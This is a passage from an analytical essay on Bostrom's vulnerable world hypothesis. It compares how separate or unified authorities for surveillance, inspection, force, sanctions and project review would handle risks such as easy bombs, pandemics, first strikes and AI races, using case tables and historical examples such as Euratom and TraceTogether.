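| Pandemic agent | Everybody, or laboratories and suppliers | 1 team in 160,000 | Before | Police, and pressure on states that refuse | Almost everybody | All |
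| Safe first strike | Governments with nuclear weapons or able to build them | None | Before | Enough to disarm a great power | Most of the world, but perhaps not the attacker's own public | All that have or could build the weapons |
| Race to deploy a risky technology | A few dozen developers | None | Before | Enough to stop a superpower's project | Experts and governments disagree | All with a leading developer |
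| Worse global warming | Fuel companies and national accounts | Almost half of humanity polluting | After | Fines and tariffs | Few people, since most do it | The largest economies first |
| Runaway mob | The mob and its recruits | Almost half the mob escaping each week | Early | Armed police | Almost everybody, including frightened members | Every state it reaches |
| Strange-matter accident | A few laboratories | None | Before | An order to suspend work | Nobody | Those that fund or host the experiment |
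| Fragile systems | Suppliers of critical goods | Many small ones, but no total collapse | Before | Ordinary regulation | Nobody | Those that regulate critical industries |

### Reasons to think the tasks are separate

Controlling one kind of actor often does nothing to control another. A government that watched its own citizens perfectly could still attack a rival, and inspectors of nuclear arsenals would not notice a lone attacker. The UK government's *Nuclear Safeguards Bill Factsheet Euratom Safeguards Inspections* explains that inspectors adjust their effort to the type and amount of nuclear material at a site, so they have to know the site exists. Somebody making a bomb from glass, metal and a battery has no declared stock for inspectors to measure or container for them to seal.

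The tasks also need different rules for deciding when to act. Leaving other harms aside, an authority should intervene when a suspect is more likely to cause a disaster if left alone than the intervention is. Searching a hobbyist's flat has almost no chance of causing a disaster, so a 1 per cent suspicion may be enough. But if trying to seize a government's warheads has a 30 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war, the authority should hold back unless it thinks the government is more than 30 per cent likely to attack. An official who acted on a 1 per cent suspicion here, as the police might, would run a 30 per cent risk of war to remove a 1 per cent risk of attack.

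Neither rule suits the other cases. A physics experiment involves no suspect, and reviewers have to weigh a small chance of disaster against the drawbacks of a delay. When people burn fuel, it is clear who is doing what, so the only question is how much to charge for it.

The cases also differ in how the public views the act. Easy bombs, deliberate pandemics and the murderous mob meet Bostrom's condition that a very large majority must strongly reject the act, but driving a car and running a particle accelerator do not. Police who used emergency powers against motorists would be using them against most of the public.

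Different bodies could handle different tasks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* reports that almost no one in the debates it surveys supports a coercive, centralized world government modelled on a national one. Scholars have turned instead to "global governance", which aims to perform similar functions through looser, less centralized arrangements. The Montreal Protocol is a good example, but such arrangements have a poor record where governments have strong reasons to defect.

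### Reasons to think one body could do them all

Every task in the table requires gathering information, analysing it and making people comply. A body that already had satellites, analysts and an enforcement arm could take on another task more cheaply than a new body could.

A single check can sometimes cover two dangers. Nielsen recalls an interview in which Ted Taylor, a leading designer of American nuclear weapons, said that a crude bomb would be alarmingly simple to make for someone who already had plutonium oxide. Nobody knows an easy way to produce that material, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty controls its distribution. Accounting for plutonium therefore helps to restrain both governments and terrorists. This works only because plutonium is scarce, so in the easy-nukes case restraining governments and restraining terrorists are again separate tasks.

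Barnett and Scher think their proposed Off Switch for AI, the ability to monitor AI development and enforce restrictions on it, would also help reduce terrorism and geopolitical instability. That is plausible for terrorists who need advanced AI to design a weapon, but a register of AI chips would not reveal a plotter who needed only household materials.

Analysts and enforcers can move between tasks more easily than sensors can. An instrument that measures refrigerant gases in the air can't find a missile, and a camera in a kitchen can't measure a country's emissions. But governments can use tariffs or military threats against a country over either its emissions or its refusal to admit inspectors.

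Coercion therefore offers the strongest case for a single capacity. To prevent a pandemic that one small team could start, an authority would have to make every state take part, including those with nuclear weapons. If each of the nine nuclear-armed states independently had a 10 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that at least one refused would be 61 per cent. An authority able to overrule a nuclear-armed government about policing its own people could probably overrule it about its weapons too. Bostrom makes the related point in a note that if one actor could impose its will on the rest of the world, a weak or latent form of global governance would presumably already exist.

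Cameras could also restrain governments if the authority ran them and exempted nobody. If presidents and missile crews had to wear the High-tech Panopticon's tags too, officers elsewhere would see them preparing an attack, though the officers would still need to stop a launch within minutes. Hardly any government would let foreigners watch its missile crews unless somebody had already defeated it, so the authority would need great force to install the cameras.

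### Which way the dependence runs

An authority able to police citizens worldwide might not be able to disarm states. Governments resist disarmament more because it weakens them against their rivals, whereas surveillance of their citizens strengthens them at home. Bostrom sees a much faster and more robust trend towards states monitoring their own citizens than towards effective global governance. An authority might therefore bring most states into a policing scheme by offering money and equipment, yet be unable to make any of them give up their warheads. The scheme would test its power to coerce only against states that kept refusing to join.

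The inference from disarmament to policing has a different weakness. An authority strong enough to disarm every state could order governments to watch their citizens, but threats can't make an incompetent police force competent. If the police had to catch all but one in every 160,000 teams, the governments' obedience would not be enough. The authority would have to train the police or send its own officers, which would take years.

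Still, that gap is easier to close. An authority that can compel governments can get cameras installed and learn from its mistakes, whereas national police forces cannot gain power over a foreign army by getting better at surveillance. Worldwide policing that no state may refuse requires power over states, but power over states does not require watching individuals as long as the dangerous weapons need large plants or rare materials. If the weapons were easy to hide, as tiny drones are, controlling states would begin to require watching individuals too.

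### Removing one power at a time

Suppose a minimal singleton has five powers: it can monitor individuals, inspect states, use force against states, impose sanctions and make payments, and review and delay dangerous projects. Suppose also that these powers together protect the world in every case, as far as any institution could. The next table shows what happens when the singleton loses only one of them. "Open" means that devastation becomes likely again, and "partly" means that whether it does depends on the details.

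| Case | No monitoring of individuals | No inspection of states | No force against states | No sanctions or payments | No review or delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy nuclear bomb | Open | Partly | Partly | Partly | Closed |
| Pandemic agent | Partly | Open | Open | Partly | Closed |
| Safe first strike | Closed | Open | Open | Closed | Closed |
| Race to deploy a risky technology | Closed | Open | Open | Closed | Open |
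| Worse global warming | Closed | Partly | Partly | Open | Closed |
| Runaway mob | Partly | Closed | Partly | Closed | Closed |
| Strange-matter accident | Closed | Closed | Closed | Closed | Open |
| Fragile systems | Closed | Closed | Closed | Open | Partly |

Each power is essential in at least one case, but none is essential in all of them. These entries are judgements, and some depend on how the technology works.

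Only the easy bomb clearly requires monitoring everyone, because its ingredients are in every home. Narrower controls and defences might be enough against a pandemic, and ordinary policing might be enough against a mob that recruited in the open.

A commenter on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* reads Bostrom as claiming only that mass surveillance would be necessary if a single malicious use of a biological agent could kill billions. The comparison suggests that surveillance is harder to replace in the case of the easy bomb, because Bostrom allows states to stop such a pandemic by any other method that is reliable enough, and nobody has described another method that would stop the easy bomb. Bostrom also writes that a general capacity to deal with inventions that put mass destruction in everybody's hands would need worldwide real-time surveillance. The commenter is right, though,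 that this argument applies to only one kind of danger and doesn't justify watching everybody to address climate change.

Without inspectors, the authority could not find hidden warheads, secret AI projects or states whose police had stopped trying. It would need inspectors less for greenhouse gas emissions, since instruments outside a country can detect some of them.

Without force, the authority could not stop a great power determined to strike first or launch a risky technology. The easy bomb would allow slightly larger gaps in enforcement. If police elsewhere stopped every attacker and nobody moved between states, the world would lose no more than 100 cities as long as unpoliced states held at most 1.25 per cent of its people, or about 100 million. For the pandemic agent, even one unpoliced state might be too many.

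Military force is a poor substitute for money. Few governments would believe a threat to start a war over missed emissions targets, and an army can't give a poor country the money for laboratory inspections. Nielsen mentions taxes on harmful technologies as a classic way to correct the market's neglect of safety. He suggests that an "AI danger tax" might work somewhat like a carbon tax, though it would have to deal with future harms as well as present ones, and some AI models also benefit people who don't pay for them. Such a tax would help most in the warming and fragile-systems cases and would be much weaker against a disaster that left nobody to pay.

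Only reviewers could prevent the strange-matter accident. They would also have to judge which projects in a technological race were too dangerous. Without them, even an authority with plenty of inspectors and soldiers would have to ban every project or allow them all.

An authority with force could in practice regain most of the other powers, though the exercise assumes that they stay removed. It could make governments hand over their police records, fine polluters and close laboratories, even if its charter gave it no such powers. An authority with reviewers but no force could not make an army obey it. Any limit on a minimal singleton therefore depends above all on who controls its force.

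The authority could have no army and borrow forces from states when it needs them. The United Nations Charter provided for members to make armed forces available to the Security Council under special agreements, but no state has concluded one. The Council instead authorizes willing states to act, as it did after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990. This arrangement has kept the UN from becoming a military power, but any of the five permanent members can veto the use of force against itself. Under similar rules, the states that matter most in the first-strike and race cases could block the authority from using force against them.

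### Would policing and governance stabilize most vulnerabilities?

Bostrom claims that preventive policing backed by ubiquitous surveillance, together with effective global governance, would stabilize "most vulnerabilities" and make it safe to continue scientific and technological development, even if the vulnerable world hypothesis is true. Part of the claim follows from his definitions, since if both capacities exist, almost no individual will evade the policing and states will cooperate. But the cases so far give little reason for confidence that any real institution could meet those definitions.

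The word "most" is also hard to interpret. Of the eight cases, the two remedies deal with the bomb, the pandemic, the first strike, the warming and the mob. They do little about the strange-matter accident, and they solve the race only if the authority can tell which projects are dangerous. But the eight cases are examples, not a fair sample of future inventions, and nobody knows whether the next black ball is more likely to be a weapon for individuals, a weapon for states or an experiment that goes wrong.

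Stabilizing most vulnerabilities may also not be enough to make progress safe. Suppose that policing and governance would stabilize any given vulnerability with a probability of 80 per cent, independently of the others. If technology produces one more black ball, civilization has an 80 per cent chance of avoiding devastation. With three black balls the chance falls to 51 per cent, with five to 33, and with ten to 11. For progress to be safe, there must be few black balls or the remedies must work against nearly all of them.

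Bostrom could reply that accidents like the strange-matter case are usually extremely improbable, and that his idea of global governance includes regulating potential black-ball technologies. An authority that regulates them could also employ reviewers. This reply is fair, but it adds a third requirement, good scientific judgement, which neither policing nor cooperation between states provides.

In a note to the same passage, Bostrom concedes that either remedy might raise civilization's total vulnerability, because global coordination and effective national policing might each make the other less likely. He gives no examples, but both effects are easy to imagine. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain's bulk interception of communications had violated the right to privacy because it lacked adequate safeguards. A stronger world court might protect privacy so well that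 no state could build the Panopticon. Conversely, a government that monitored all its citizens could silence campaigners for arms control and would have less reason to negotiate.

Ćirković adds that totalitarianism would arguably be most successful against Type-2b vulnerabilities, because intrusive surveillance would probably detect any prolonged or coordinated social process. He thinks it would worsen Type-1 and Type-2a vulnerabilities in particular. A dictatorship that watches everything could detect illegal refrigerants or a growing mob, but it could also choose to ignore them, and ordinary pollution can be remedied without such a regime.

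The order in which the two capacities develop also matters. If national surveillance grows faster than global governance, as Bostrom observes, the world may spend decades with strong policing and weak governance, and policing alone might make war between states more likely. As an invented example, if surveillance cut the yearly risk of devastation by individuals from 0.3 to 0.1 per cent but raised the yearly risk from war between states from 0.5 to 0.8 per cent, the total would rise from 0.8 to 0.9 per cent. Developing only one capacity could therefore be more dangerous than developing neither.

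This is an argument for building governance first, which is the much harder half, and for using narrow measures wherever the danger is already visible. A government that expected the next black ball to be a pathogen could invest in screening and vaccines instead of surveillance cameras. Someone with no idea what to expect has a stronger reason to want every power, and the argument for a general capacity depends mostly on that ignorance.

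### Separate mandates over shared machinery

If several tasks need the same machinery, separate authorities might share it, each with a mandate for its own task. Nuclear inspection in Europe has worked roughly this way for decades. Euratom, the European Union's nuclear body, enforces European law on companies directly. EU Monitor's *Regulation 2005/302* describes rules that applied to any person or business running an installation for producing, storing or using nuclear material. The IAEA checks on governments, but both bodies need measurements from the same plants.

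According to an IAEA account, inspections under the early sharing arrangements, which included joint teams, took more effort than the agency wanted and duplicated work unnecessarily. At two plants that made fuel from mixed uranium and plutonium oxides, the IAEA alone needed 650 and 400 person-days. In April 1992 the two bodies agreed to use common methods and instruments and to assign each job to one person, with quality checks that let each body reach its own conclusions. The IAEA's *Agreement Reached on Integrated Safeguards in European Union* (2010) announced further arrangements covering every EU state that had significant nuclear activities but no nuclear weapons.

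The arrangement is encouraging because the two bodies share the work without either having to trust the other's verdict. It also has advantages that a global police system would lack. Both bodies look for the same thing, the governments involved want to show that they are complying, and a seal on a container reveals very little about anyone's private life.

Machinery can also pass to a new owner. When the United Kingdom left Euratom, the British government took ownership of the inspection equipment at British sites, and a national regulator took over the inspections. The change was orderly and the regulator's task was much the same, but cameras would work just as well for an owner with quite different aims.

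The record is more mixed for systems that hold information about people. In 2020 Singapore's government said it would use data from its TraceTogether app only to trace the contacts of people with Covid-19. In January 2021 it disclosed that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations. Parliament then limited police access to seven categories of serious crime. The European Union created its Eurodac database of asylum seekers' fingerprints to work out which country should handle each claim. Since 2015 police have also been able to search it when investigating terrorism and other serious crimes.

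Inspection of states has suffered from the same problem. In the 1990s a UN commission searched Iraq for banned weapons with help from national intelligence services. Early in 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used the operation to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications. Later that year the UN replaced the commission with one that employed its own inspectors instead of borrowing them from governments. The change was sensible, but the reports had already given Iraq a good argument for keeping inspectors out.

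Some mandates do not expand. Germany's toll system photographs lorries on its motorways, and the law forbids using the data for anything except tolls. Interior ministers have proposed giving the police access, without success. The German law set a clear, absolute limit, whereas Singapore's general criminal law already contradicted its government's promise.

*Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates*, a blog post, argues that a central authority for urgent problems should have the narrowest possible mandate, so that lesser priorities don't distract or disorganize it. Its cautionary example is the American federal government, whose original responsibilities were mainly defence and economic integration. The Tenth Amendment reserved other powers to the states and the people.

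Wickard v. Filburn, a 1942 US Supreme Court case, shows how such limits can weaken. The court held that Congress's power to regulate commerce between states allowed it to restrict the wheat that an Ohio farmer grew partly to feed his own animals. One farmer's wheat had little effect on the national market, but the wheat of many such farmers would affect it. The same reasoning applies to a Type-2b vulnerability. An authority with a mandate to control small harms that add up could easily extend that mandate, because almost anything adds up when eight billion people do it. To prevent this, its charter would have to name a specific harm, such as greenhouse gas emissions, rather than cover all small harms that add up.

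Hobson and Corry raise a similar worry about protecting humanity in general, saying that researchers on existential risk already want to guard against a growing range of possible dangers, including scientific research and the spread of knowledge. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers a case in which the power itself grows. It takes seriously the possibility that the first project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most intellectual work, might become a world government. It tentatively prefers a government-led project, because companies' governance structures are neither designed for political power nor tested on it. A government project would start with better rules, but those rules would have to keep working as the project became much more powerful.

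Requiring several bodies to approve any extension of a mandate would help if they judged independently. If each of three independent bodies had a 10 per cent chance of agreeing to an extension in any given year, all three would agree in only one year in 1,000 on average, and the chance of an extension within 50 years would be about 5 per cent. But if emergencies that frightened all three into agreeing came every ten years on average, an extension within 50 years would be almost certain.

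Separate bodies may also fail to share what they know, and this matters more when fewer failures are acceptable. In early 2000 the CIA knew that one future 11 September hijacker had an American visa and that another had flown to Los Angeles, but the FBI began looking for them only in late August 2001. Two bodies that share nuclear seals can tolerate an occasional misunderstanding, because there is usually time to investigate when material goes missing. Police who may miss only one team in 160,000 could not allow many such gaps, and merging files to close them would remove part of the separation meant to protect everybody else.
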